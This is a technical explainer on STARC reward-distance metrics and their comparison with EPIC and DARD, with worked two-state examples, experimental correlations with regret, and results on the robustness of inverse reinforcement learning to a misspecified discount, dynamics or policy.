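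EPIC's correction is a special case of the value correction in VAL. It corresponds to an environment where every action sends the agent to a random state drawn from D_S, and π draws its actions from D_A. The value of a state is then m(s), the average reward for leaving it, plus a constant. Substituting this into −V^π(s) + γV^π(s') gives exactly the terms that EPIC adds to the reward. VAL uses the actual dynamics instead, and also averages over the next state.

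Skalse and colleagues say that V^π could come from a different environment than the training environment, such as one designed to make the computation easy. This works for shaping, which shifts values by −Φ(s) under any dynamics, but it does not always work for S'-redistribution. If the other environment allows transitions that τ rules out, changing the rewards for those transitions changes V^π and therefore the canonical reward.

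### The two-state example

Let π choose a0 or a1 with equal probability. Under R_A, π earns 0.5 per step on average from either state, so both states have a value of 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1. Under R_B, leaving state 0 earns 1 on average and leaving state 1 earns −1. The next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so later rewards average zero, and the values are 1 for state 0 and −1 for state 1.

| State and action | R_A | c(R_A) | R_B | c(R_B) |
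|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, a0 | 0 | 0 − 1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5 | 0 | 0 − 1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5 |
| 0, a1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 | 2 | 2 − 1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0.5 |
| 1, a0 | 0 | 0 − 1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5 | −2 | −2 + 1 + 0.5·1 = −0.5 |
| 1, a1 | 1 | 1 − 1 + 0.5·1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 + 1 + 0.5·(−1) = 0.5 |

The canonical rewards are identical, so the distance is 0. With the L2 norm for both n and m, R_switch is at distance √2 (about 1.41) from R_A, and −R_A is at the maximum distance of 2. Halving these distances gives the EPIC values of 0.71 and 1. The two methods agree here because a random action in this environment leads to a random state.

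The reward that gives 100 for the impossible transition (0, a0, 1) has an EPIC distance of 0.84 from R_A, but its STARC distance from R_A is 0 because VAL never evaluates that transition. The STARC distance between R_ring and R_jump is also 0, while their DARD distance is 0.62.

A different π gives a different representative. If π always takes a1, R_A and R_B both become −1 for a0 and 0 for a1. The distance between them is still zero, but the distance between R_A and R_switch rises from 1.41 to 1.70. The choice of π therefore doesn't affect which rewards are at distance zero, but it does affect the other distances, so researchers should report π with their results.

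### The shortest representative

Skalse and colleagues call a canonicalisation minimal for a norm if it maps every reward R to the reward with the smallest norm among those that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. They prove that every L2 norm, weighted or not, has exactly one minimal canonicalisation.

The proof uses the fact that shaping and S'-redistribution each add a term to the reward. Let Y be the set of rewards that these transformations can produce from the zero reward. Y is a linear subspace, meaning that sums and scalar multiples of its members are also in Y. Any reward R therefore splits uniquely into a part R_Y in Y and a part R_X perpendicular to everything in Y. The minimal canonicalisation keeps only R_X, so it is an orthogonal projection.

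Shaping or redistributing R changes only R_Y. The squared length of R is the squared length of R_X plus that of R_Y, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the shortest equivalent reward is the one with R_Y = 0.

In the two-state environment, the projection of R_A assigns −0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.6 to the transitions 0→0, 0→1, 1→0 and 1→1, and zero to impossible transitions. On the four possible transitions, it equals R_A shaped by Φ(0) = 1.2 and Φ(1) = 0.8. Its length over those transitions is 0.89, compared with 1 for the VAL representative, 1.41 for R_A and 2.83 for R_B. The zero-divergence rule of Jenner and colleagues applies the same idea to shaping alone.

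Skalse and colleagues found that the minimal canonicalisation required too much computation for their experiments and consider it better suited to theory.

### Dividing by the range of returns

The normalisation step can also use the gap between the best and worst expected return:

n(R) = max J(π) − min J(π), over all policies π

This is a norm on canonical rewards but not on all rewards, because a nonzero pure shaping term has a range of zero. If a canonical reward has a range of zero, every policy gets the same return under it, as under the zero reward. The two rewards then differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution, so they have the same representative, and the canonical reward must itself be zero. The triangle inequality holds because the best return under R₁ + R₂ is at most the sum of the best returns under R₁ and R₂, and the worst return is at least the sum of the worst returns.

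In the two-state environment, the range under R_A is 2 − 0 = 2. Dividing by it turns the VAL rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 into −0.25 and 0.25. After this step, every reward that ranks some policies above others has a range of exactly 1, so a difference in return is a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. However, computing the range requires finding both of those policies, which in a large environment takes the training that a direct comparison is meant to avoid.

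### Policies as points and rewards as directions

STARC also has a geometric interpretation. Each policy π has a list of discounted visit frequencies, or occupancy measure, with one entry for each transition:

η^π(s, a, s') = the sum over t of γᵗ · P(S_t = s, A_t = a, S_{t+1} = s')

J(π) is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward for its transition. The policy therefore affects its return only through these frequencies.

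| Policy | 0→0 | 0→1 | 1→0 | 1→1 | J under R_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Stay in the current state | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Switch state at every step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Always a0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each row gives the coordinates of a point. The points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. In the two-state environment it has two dimensions, so it is a four-sided figure with the policies in the table at its corners.

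A reward defines a direction in this space, and policies further along it earn more. Only the part of the direction parallel to the polytope makes some policies earn more than others. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to every policy's return, and is exactly the shaping and S'-redistribution that canonicalisation removes. For an environment with 32 states and 4 actions, a reward is a list of 4,096 numbers, but the polytope has only 96 dimensions.

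Two rewards thus disagree about policies to the extent that their projected directions differ. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure distance by the angle between the projections, which is a STARC metric. According to Skalse and colleagues, every other STARC metric is within constant factors of this angle. These factors can make a noticeable difference. For example, the projections of R_A and R_switch are 90 degrees apart, but VAL with the policy that always takes a1 puts the two rewards 117 degrees apart, because VAL is not an orthogonal projection.

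The angle depends on more than the best policy. The earlier change to R_A, a reward of −10 for moving from state 1 to state 0, leaves the best policy the same but turns the projection by 58 degrees.

Conversely, a gradual change in direction can change the best policy abruptly. If we add a growing multiple of R_switch to R_A, always taking a1 stays optimal until the multiple reaches 2/3, at an angle of about 37 degrees. Beyond that, the optimal policy jumps to another corner of the polytope and switches state at every step, which lowers its return under R_A by half the range of possible returns.

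Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to explain Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure when people optimise it. They trained policies with increasing intensity on imperfect stand-ins for the true reward, in grids, trees and randomly generated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return peaked and then fell as optimisation continued.

### Zero distance means the same ordering

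For any STARC metric, d(R₁, R₂) = 0 exactly when R₁ and R₂ order all policies the same way. The proof that zero distance implies the same ordering is short. Because m is a metric, the standardised rewards must be equal. If both are zero, R₁ and R₂ each give all policies the same value. Otherwise, c(R₁) is a positive multiple of c(R₂), and R₁ and R₂ have the same ordering because both c and positive scaling preserve it.

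The other direction uses Skalse and Abate's theorem that rewards with the same ordering differ only by positive scaling, shaping and S'-redistribution, so R₂ = kR₁ + Y₀, with k > 0 and Y₀ in the subspace Y. Because c is linear and maps everything in Y to zero, c(R₂) = k·c(R₁). Dividing by the norm removes k, so the standardised rewards are equal and the distance is zero.

The theorem itself follows from the geometry. Suppose two rewards order all policies the same way.

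1. They agree about which policies tie, so the surfaces of equal return inside the polytope are the same for both.
2. Skalse and Abate prove that the polytope really does extend in all |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. These surfaces therefore fix the projected direction of each reward, up to its length. As both rewards also agree on which side is better, the projection of R₂ is a positive multiple k of the projection of R₁. If both projections are zero, any k will do.
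3. The difference R₂ − kR₁ has a projection of zero, so it gives every policy the same return.
4. Such a difference can only be shaping combined with S'-redistribution, which we can check by counting dimensions. After averaging over next states to remove S'-redistribution, a reward has |S||A| numbers. The polytope accounts for |S||A| − |S| dimensions, which leaves |S|. Shaping supplies exactly |S|, since we can choose the potential of each state freely.

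In the two-state environment the averaged reward has four numbers, of which shaping accounts for two and the ordering for the other two.

Skalse and colleagues compare the result to the standard fact that two utility functions over a finite set of choices rank all lotteries the same way exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. We can therefore represent each set of preferences with a single function by fixing the utility of one choice at 0 and scaling the function to length 1. For rewards, the choices correspond to trajectories. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that shaping R corresponds to adding a constant to the return G, and positive scaling of R corresponds to positive scaling of G. But a policy can't produce every lottery over trajectories, because the next state depends on chance once the agent has acted.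 Rewards can therefore also differ by S'-redistribution without changing the ordering of policies.

### Estimating a STARC distance

In a small environment, a computer can calculate the distance exactly, in time polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. For larger ones, including those with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues propose an approximation based on VAL:

1. Pick a policy π and keep it fixed. They use the uniformly random policy because it is simple and explores on its own.
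2. For each of the two rewards, train a neural network to predict V^π. The agent acts according to π, and each update moves the prediction for s towards R(s, a, s') + γV^π(s').
3. Sample state-action pairs, sample next states for them from the environment, and average R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S') to get the canonical rewards.
4. Estimate the norms and the distance from these samples.

The last step doesn't require knowing how many transitions exist. An L_p norm of a list with N entries is N^(1/p) times the p-th root of the average of |entry|^p. If n and m use the same L_p norm, the factor N^(1/p) appears in both and cancels, so averages over uniformly sampled transitions are enough. In continuous environments, an integral replaces the sum, and sampling can estimate that too.

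Another option is to finish as EPIC does, with the Pearson distance between the canonical rewards.

The procedure trains networks only to evaluate a fixed policy, so it avoids the harder problem of finding a good policy and the false negatives that come from failing to find one.

Errors in the value networks are the main weakness. A wrong value function is still a potential, so the estimated canonical reward still ranks policies as R does. But each reward has its own network, and different errors shape the two rewards differently, so even equivalent rewards get a nonzero estimated distance. In the two-state example, if the network for R_B gives state 1 a value of −0.8 instead of −1, the estimated distance between R_A and R_B is 0.20 instead of 0. EPIC avoids this problem because its shared batch of samples cancels the shaping exactly. In a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues found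 estimated distances noticeably larger than the real ones.

### A new environment needs a new measurement

STARC depends on τ and γ, which *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) writes as subscripts on the distance. Skalse and colleagues don't consider the dependence on τ a meaningful limitation. VAL needs only samples of next states, which any reinforcement learning setting provides. Someone who wants to know how a reward will behave in another environment can take the samples there.

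This answer works when the other environment is available for testing. If it isn't, the distance measured in the training environment can be badly misleading. In the original two-state environment, R_A and the reward that assigns 100 to (0, a0, 1) are at distance 0. If a0 moves the agent from state 0 to state 1 one time in ten, the same two rewards are at distance 1.88, close to the maximum of 2, using the uniformly random policy and L2 norms as before.

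The EPIC distance between these two rewards is 0.84 in both environments if the coverage distribution stays the same. That distance is misleading in the first environment, where the difference between the rewards doesn't matter, but it is a useful warning about the second, where it does. STARC gives a more relevant answer when the deployment dynamics are known or can be sampled, while EPIC is the more cautious choice when the dynamics may change in unknown ways.

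If STARC's first step removes only shaping and the other two steps stay the same, the result is a family of distances that don't depend on τ. EPIC belongs to this family.

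## STARC tested on random environments and a simulated arm

Skalse and colleagues tested STARC in two experiments. The first compared many distances by how closely they tracked regret in small random environments, where a computer can calculate every canonical reward exactly. The second estimated STARC distances for a simulated robot arm, where exact calculation is impossible.

### Random environments and random rewards

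Each environment had 32 states, 4 actions, a discount of 0.95 and a uniform starting distribution. To build the transition function, the researchers drew a number from a standard normal distribution for every combination of state, action and next state. They replaced each number below 1 with −20 and converted the results into probabilities proportional to their exponentials. This left each action with about 5 likely next states on average, and each of the others typically had a probability below one in a billion. Without the replacement, every action could lead to almost any state, and the agent's choices would hardly matter.

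The rewards also started as normal random numbers, one for each of the 4,096 combinations. The researchers then altered them at random:

- With a probability of 20%, they set every reward below 3 to zero, which leaves about five or six nonzero rewards.
- With a probability of 70%, they multiplied all the rewards by a number between 0 and 10.
- With a probability of 30%, they added a constant between 0 and 10.
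- With a probability of 50%, they added shaping from a random potential.

The last three changes don't affect the ordering of policies, so a good metric should ignore them.

Two rewards drawn this way are nearly always unrelated, so the distance between them would usually be large. To get closer pairs, Skalse and colleagues moved from one random reward to another in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. They did this 16 times in each of 192 environments, which gave 49,152 pairs. They chose this total in advance to rule out cherry-picking. Each group of 16 pairs shares the same two endpoints, so the pairs provide somewhat less evidence than 49,152 independent pairs would.

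### How the experiment measured regret

Let R₁ and R₂ be the two rewards in a pair, and π₁ and π₂ their optimal policies. The researchers found these policies, and the worst policy under each reward, with value iteration, a standard algorithm for solving small environments. They then estimated each policy's return from 32 simulated episodes, one from each starting state, and calculated

regret = ½ · [J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂)] / [max J₁ − min J₁] + ½ · [J₂(π₂) − J₂(π₁)] / [max J₂ − min J₂]

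This is 0 when each reward's optimal policy is also optimal under the other reward, and 1 when each policy is the worst possible under the other reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a small STARC distance guarantees small worst-case regret relative to the range of returns. That guarantee uses a broader kind of regret than the experiment does, covering every pair of policies that the two rewards might rank differently. In the two-state environment, the earlier change to R_A, a reward of −10 for moving from state 1 to state 0, leaves the best policy the same, so the experiment's formula gives a regret of 0. But always taking a0 has a higher return under the changed reward than switching state at every step, and under R_A its return is lower by half the range of returns. With L2 norms and a uniformly random policy, VAL, STARC's value-based canonicalisation, gives a distance of 0.92 between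 the two rewards, on a scale that runs to 2. That distance makes sense for the broader kind of regret, but the experiment would count it against VAL.

Regret between optimal policies can also jump. In the earlier example of adding a growing multiple of R_switch to R_A, the formula gives 0 until the optimal policy changes, and then 0.25. A distance that grows smoothly cannot match this jump. The simulated returns also contain some noise, so even a very good metric would have a correlation with regret below 1.

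### What the correlations show

Skalse and colleagues combined six ways of canonicalising a reward with seven ways of normalising it and six ways of measuring the final distance. They dropped some combinations for which an optimisation algorithm failed to converge, leaving 222 distances. The paper counts 223 metrics because it also includes regret.

Two of the six canonicalisations were new. VALPotential makes the same value correction as VAL but does not average over next states, so it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution. MinimalPotential picks the reward with the smallest norm among those that differ only by shaping. The table gives the correlation with regret when normalisation and distance use the same norm, and the highest correlation in any combination. The weighted norms multiply each transition's contribution by its probability under τ.

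| Canonicalisation | L2 | L1 | Weighted L2 | Weighted L1 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.615 | 0.598 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.823 | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.835 | 0.861 |
| MinimalPotential | 0.778 | 0.815 | – | – | 0.815 |
| VALPotential | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.876 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

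In the L2 column, the four methods that remove only shaping all have correlations between 0.778 and 0.782, so how a method removes shaping made almost no difference here. VAL differs from VALPotential only by also averaging over next states, which raised the correlation from 0.782 to 0.856.

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms, and it also beat DARD's in 40. Normalisation mattered even more than canonicalisation. Without it, no distance had a correlation above 0.333, which is unsurprising because most of the rewards had been rescaled at random.

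*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, which introduced SRRD, calls STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal and objects to the computation needed to estimate value functions. That objection is fair for large environments. But "marginal" understates the improvement with L2 norms, where EPIC leaves 39% of the variation in regret unexplained (one minus the squared correlation) and VAL leaves 27%.

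The comparison is somewhat unfair to EPIC, though. The version that scored 0.778 gives equal weight to all 4,096 transitions, about five-sixths of which practically never happen. Gleave and colleagues advise covering transitions that could plausibly occur. Using the weighted L2 norm comes close to this, since it amounts to sampling states and actions uniformly and then sampling the next state from the environment. This raises EPIC's correlation to 0.823, which closes more than half of the gap to VAL.

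### Why equivalent metrics differ in accuracy

All STARC metrics are within constant factors of one another, yet the normalised VAL metrics in the experiment had correlations from 0.707 to 0.873.

The constants allow large differences between metrics. VAL produces 128 numbers in these environments, one for each state and action. The L1 distance adds up the gaps between two rewards over all 128, while the L∞ distance takes only the largest gap. For the same largest gap, the sum can be anywhere from 1 to 128 times as large. Both metrics give distance zero to the same pairs of rewards, but they can differ on which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one. With L1 normalisation, the L1 distance had a correlation of 0.873 with regret, and the L∞ distance had a correlation of 0.749. This is probably because the largest gap may be in a state that has little effect on the return, whereas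 a sum depends less on any single state.

Equivalence up to constant factors therefore doesn't show which STARC metric to use. Skalse and colleagues leave that question to further experiments, and note that their own experiments covered only small random environments.

### Weighting by the dynamics

VALPotential, which isn't a STARC canonicalisation, had the highest correlation in the experiment, 0.876. It was normalised with the ordinary L1 norm and measured with the weighted one. Skalse and colleagues suggest that weighting has a similar effect to removing S'-redistribution. Many of the rewards that S'-redistribution can change are for transitions that never occur, and a weighted norm multiplies those rewards by a probability of practically zero.

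The weighted norm is only a partial substitute. When an action succeeds half the time, it still gives a nonzero distance between a reward of 1 for success alone and a reward of 0.5 for either outcome, while VAL maps both to the same canonical reward. VALPotential can therefore match VAL's average accuracy in these environments, but it lacks VAL's guarantee that equivalent rewards are at distance zero.

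Weighting makes no difference to VAL itself under L1 or L2. VAL's canonical reward does not depend on the next state, and the probabilities of the next states sum to 1, so the weighted and ordinary norms differ only by a constant factor.

For the other methods, mixing weighted and ordinary norms can make the metric nearly useless. One EPIC variant, normalised with the weighted L∞ norm and measured with the ordinary one, had a correlation of only 0.052. Its normalisation gives little weight to transitions that almost never happen, but its distance is the largest gap on any transition, however unlikely. That gap is usually on one of these rare transitions, where it has nothing to do with how an agent behaves.

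### Estimated distances for a robot arm

The second experiment used Reacher, the robot-arm task that Wulfe and colleagues had adapted for DARD, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The true reward is minus the distance to the target, minus a penalty for large actions. The rewards that Skalse and colleagues compared with it included the following:

| Reward | Construction | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
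|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | The true reward plus shaping from a random linear potential | 0.8968 | 0 |
| Second target | The true reward minus 0.2 times the distance to another point | 1.2570 | Unknown |
| Random | A random linear function of the state, action and next state | 1.3778 | Unknown |
| Negated | The true reward multiplied by −1 | 1.706 | 2 |

The estimates put the four rewards in a sensible order, but the errors are large. The estimate of 0.8968 is about 0.45 when halved to match EPIC's scale, while equivalent rewards for PointMass had an estimated distance below 0.001 in the EPIC experiments.

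Each estimate used one value network per reward, under a uniformly random policy. The researchers sampled states and actions uniformly and used the simulator to find the next states, so the sample contained no impossible transitions.

An error e(s) in a value network adds γe(s') − e(s) to the canonical reward. With Reacher's discount of 0.99, an error that is the same in every state almost cancels, but if the error changes from s to s', that change is added almost in full. The network must be highly accurate because values can be around 100 times as large as the reward for a single step, so a 1% error in a value can be as large as that reward.

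Sampling probably makes these errors worse, because a network learns from the states that the random policy visits, while the distance uses states drawn uniformly, including some that the policy may rarely reach. Using more transitions in the final step would make the average more precise but would not correct the networks.

Independent errors in the two networks weaken the correlation between the canonical rewards. With L2 norms, this moves the estimated distance towards 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimate of 0.8968 for equivalent rewards corresponds to a correlation of 0.60 instead of 1, and the estimate of 1.706 for opposite rewards corresponds to −0.46 instead of −1. The same bias probably affects the second-target reward, since its estimate of 1.2570 is surprisingly close to 1.41 for a reward that adds only a small term to the true one.

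A bias like this can leave the ranking intact, because it pulls all the distances towards the same point. But it also means that the estimate of 0.8968 could not show that the shaped copy was equivalent to the true reward, since a reward with a real but moderate error could have received the same number. A very small estimate would not have proved equivalence either, because two networks that make the same large mistake can make different rewards look alike.

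The shaped copy is still useful for checking the method. Anyone estimating STARC distances can add known shaping to a reward and measure the distance between the two versions. Any distance between them is error, and it indicates roughly how large other distances must be to be meaningful. In Reacher this error was about 0.9, so the gap of 0.12 between the second-target and random rewards is weak evidence that the estimates can distinguish those two.

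### Distance and performance in larger tasks

The Reacher test compares the estimates with what we would expect from how the rewards were built. It doesn't show whether the estimates predict how well trained policies perform. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests this for EPIC. It examined methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, and measured the EPIC distance between the best reward at each iteration and the benchmark's own reward. The tasks came from MuJoCo and MT10, a set of ten robot manipulation tasks.

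The distance hardly predicted performance. Its rank correlation with the benchmark score was −0.08 on MT10 and +0.08 on MuJoCo, although it reached ±0.4 on individual tasks. Revising the rewards did not bring them closer to the benchmark's reward.

Several features of the test made a strong correlation unlikely. It included only the best reward from each iteration, which excluded the clearly bad ones, and EPIC had also failed to rank the good rewards against each other in PointMaze. The transitions came from a competent policy, so they had the kind of narrow coverage that hid the error in Mirage. The canonicalisation used 128 samples, compared with 32,768 in the main experiments by Gleave and colleagues. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using distance from a reference reward to choose among rewards that already work, because a reward can be far from the reference and still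 train a policy that scores well.

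## STARC used to study errors in inverse reinforcement learning

The experiments so far needed a known true reward, but a proof can instead consider every reward function that might be the true one and establish how far it could be from the one the learning method returns. Two papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate take this approach to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour: *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and the longer *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

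Some engineers use inverse reinforcement learning only to make a machine copy an expert, so a wrong reward does them no harm if the copy is good. The two papers are about using it to find out what a person actually wants, where an error in the reward matters in itself.

### Three models of the demonstrator

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a behavioural model, which is a function f that takes a reward R and gives the policy that a person with that reward would follow. The three usual models from section one can be written in terms of Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the entropy H, which measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions.

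- An optimal demonstrator takes only actions with the highest Q*.
- A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). The larger β is, the fewer mistakes the demonstrator makes.
- A maximal causal entropy demonstrator maximises the expected discounted sum of R(s, a, s') + αH(π(s)), where α sets the value of acting unpredictably.

In the two-state environment, Q* under R_A is 2 for a1 and 1 for a0 in both states. The optimal demonstrator always takes a1. The Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 takes it with probability e²/(e² + e), or about 73% of the time. The third model with α = 1 also gives 73%, because the same future rewards are available from both states.

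In other environments the last two models can differ. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes the best action most often, while a maximal causal entropy demonstrator may favour a slightly worse action that leaves more room for error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification* gives the example of a traveller who picks a direct train over a faster route that has connections they could miss.

### What unlimited data leaves open

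Suppose first that the behavioural model is right and the data are unlimited, so that the algorithm has the demonstrator's exact policy. It can still return any reward R for which f(R) equals that policy. The diameter of this set of rewards, the largest distance between any two of them, measures how much ambiguity about the reward remains. Each observed policy has its own set, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls the largest of the sets' diameters the upper diameter and the smallest the lower diameter.

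Both works use the STARC distance with the shortest representative and L2 norms. They halve this distance so that opposite rewards are at distance 1, which makes it equal to the sine of half the angle between the two projected rewards. The choice of distance matters because a small STARC distance guarantees small worst-case regret relative to the range of returns, as Skalse and colleagues proved.

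Both diameters are 0 for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. Two rewards produce the same policy under these models exactly when they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so every reward that fits the data orders all policies correctly.

The optimality model leaves the reward function more ambiguous. The earlier version of R_A with a reward of −10 for moving from state 1 to state 0 has the same optimal policy as R_A but is at distance 0.48 from it. The upper diameter in the two-state environment is about 0.80. It comes from the rewards that make switching state at every step optimal, and the directions of these rewards span 107 degrees. The lower diameter is 0, because a demonstrator who treats all actions as optimal in every state must be indifferent between all policies.

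These results hold only if people use the reward in the environment where the algorithm learned it. If the dynamics differ for even one state-action pair, the upper and lower diameters are both 1 for all three models. The same happens if the discount differs, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes in at least one state. Since even the lower diameter is 1, no observed policy is informative enough to prevent the problem. According to the paper, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that combining data from several environments reduces the ambiguity.

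### Tolerating a wrong model

Real people don't follow any of the three models exactly. Let g be the function that describes how the demonstrator really behaves, and let R* be the true reward. The algorithm takes the policy g(R*) as input and returns a reward R_h that would produce the same policy under the model f, so f(R_h) = g(R*). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if every such R_h is within ε of R*, whatever R* is.

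The full definition adds three conditions. The functions f and g must differ, and f must be able to produce every policy that g produces, since otherwise the algorithm could observe a policy that no reward explains under f. Rewards that give the same policy under f must also lie within ε of each other. This last condition excludes a model f that succeeds only because g never produces the policies for which f leaves the reward too ambiguous.

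Some mistakes are harmless under this definition. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any error in β. A demonstrator with β = 2 and the reward R_A takes a1 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 infers the reward 2R_A, which is at distance 0 from R_A. The maximal causal entropy model tolerates any error in α for the same reason. Neither model tolerates any other mistake if the distance must be exactly 0.

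If some error is acceptable, these two models tolerate g exactly when g behaves as f would under a reward at most ε from the original. Not counting changes that preserve the ordering of policies, the reward can change by up to sin(2 arcsin ε) times the length of the canonical reward, or about 20% of that length for ε = 0.1. This formula is from the longer work. The 2024 paper has ε/2 in place of ε, which does not fit the halved distance.

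The optimality model tolerates nothing once ε is small enough, since it already leaves too much open when the data are perfect.

### A discount that is wrong by 0.01

In the two-state environment, an error of only 0.01 in the discount can reverse the learned preferences. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, as the algorithm assumes, but discounts by 0.49 instead of the assumed 0.5. The learned reward is then used with a discount of 0.5.

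The true reward could be R_A. It could also be R_C, which is R_A shaped for the demonstrator's discount of 0.49 with Φ(0) = 0 and Φ(1) = 200.

| Transition | R_A | Added by shaping | R_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0→0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0→1 | 1 | 0.49·200 = 98 | 99 |
| 1→0 | 0 | −200 | −200 |
| 1→1 | 1 | 98 − 200 = −102 | −101 |

At a discount of 0.49, the shaping has no effect on behaviour, so the demonstrator takes a1 73% of the time under either reward. At a discount of 0.5, always taking a1 earns an average of −102 under R_C, while always taking a0 earns −100. Harmless shaping at 0.5 would add 100 for each arrival in state 1, but R_C adds only 98. This shortfall of 2 is larger than the reward of 1 in R_A, so R_C ranks policies in the same order as −R_A, and the distance between R_A and R_C is 1.

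The algorithm receives the same policy in both cases, so it cannot determine which reward produced it. By the triangle inequality, any reward it returns must be at least 0.5 from one of the two original rewards.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves this in general. If shaping doesn't affect the policy that a behavioural model predicts, the model is not ε-robust to a wrong discount for any ε below 0.5, however small the error in the discount. All three standard models meet this condition on shaping. The environment again only needs to have at least one state where actions affect the next state.

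The proof also covers the reverse case, in which people will use the demonstrator's discount and the algorithm's discount is wrong. The true reward could then be R_A and the algorithm could return R_C, because both rewards fit the data perfectly at the algorithm's discount.

Getting the discount exactly right is unrealistic. The paper notes that estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and much evidence suggests that human discounting is closer to hyperbolic than exponential. Whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting is an open question.

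### Wrong dynamics

Errors about the dynamics cause the same problem through S'-redistribution. If S'-redistribution doesn't affect a model's predictions, the model is not ε-robust to wrong dynamics for any ε below 0.5. This holds even if the assumed and real dynamics differ for only one action in one state, however slightly.

The 2024 paper illustrates this with a grid whose opposite edges join up. The demonstrator walks on a slippery floor, where trying to go right is equally likely to lead right, up-right or down-right, and the other directions work the same way. The algorithm assumes that every move goes where the demonstrator intends.

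Suppose one reward gives 1 for any movement to the right, including diagonally, −1 for any movement to the left, and 0 for going straight up or down. A second reward gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left and 0 again for straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under the second reward, the same as under the first. Trying to go up or down earns 0 on average under both. A demonstrator therefore behaves identically under either reward. On a dry floor the diagonals never occur, so the two rewards are exact opposites.

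### Small errors in the observed policy

Even with the right model, discount and dynamics, the algorithm has to estimate the demonstrator's policy from a limited number of actions. The estimate will be slightly off, and ideally this should cause only a small error in the inferred reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* proves that a behavioural model is ε-robust to every change in policy of size up to δ exactly when rewards more than ε apart always produce policies more than δ apart. If policies are compared by a measure similar to Euclidean distance, no continuous behavioural model meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. This includes the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models.

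The reason is that very weak opposite preferences produce nearly the same behaviour. With β = 1, a demonstrator with the reward 0.01R_A takes a1 50.25% of the time, and one with −0.01R_A takes it 49.75% of the time, even though the distance between the two rewards is 1. The algorithm would have to observe about 160,000 choices for either figure to be two standard errors from an even split.

### How far the negative results reach

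This last result depends heavily on STARC's rescaling, which gives weak preferences the same weight as strong ones. Under 0.01R_A, the best and worst policies differ in return by only 0.02, so mistaking one of these rewards for the other loses very little return in the demonstrator's own units.

Skalse and Abate prove that excluding small rewards does not solve the problem if "small" refers to the raw reward, because shaping can give a reward any length without strengthening the preference it expresses. A lower limit on the length of the canonical reward would exclude weak preferences. An upper limit is also needed, because strong preferences make behaviour almost deterministic. For example, with β = 1, a demonstrator takes a1 more than 99.99% of the time in both states under 10R_A and also under ten times the changed reward with the penalty of 10, although these two rewards are 0.48 apart.

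With both limits, small errors in the policy do imply small errors in the reward for the Boltzmann-rational model. The model is then a continuous one-to-one function on a closed and bounded set of canonical rewards, so its inverse is continuous too. This argument doesn't establish how accurate the policy estimate has to be, and the limits still need justification.

The results about discount and dynamics don't depend on STARC in this way. They also hold under a weaker standard that requires only the right optimal policies. Under that standard, the Boltzmann-rational model works for any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, but not if it assumes the wrong discount or dynamics.

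The results would be even worse under EPIC. Starting from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1. All three behavioural models would therefore fail even with perfect data and no misspecification, and EPIC could not distinguish a good model from a bad one.

A stronger objection is that the results on discount and dynamics concern worst cases. A single pair of rewards is enough to prove that a model isn't robust, and R_C is a strange thing for a person to want. The theorems hold for arbitrarily small mistakes because they place no limit on how extreme the rewards can be. In the two-state environment, the ordering reverses only if the potentials of the two states differ by more than 100 when the discount is wrong by 0.01, and by more than 1,000 when it is wrong by 0.001.

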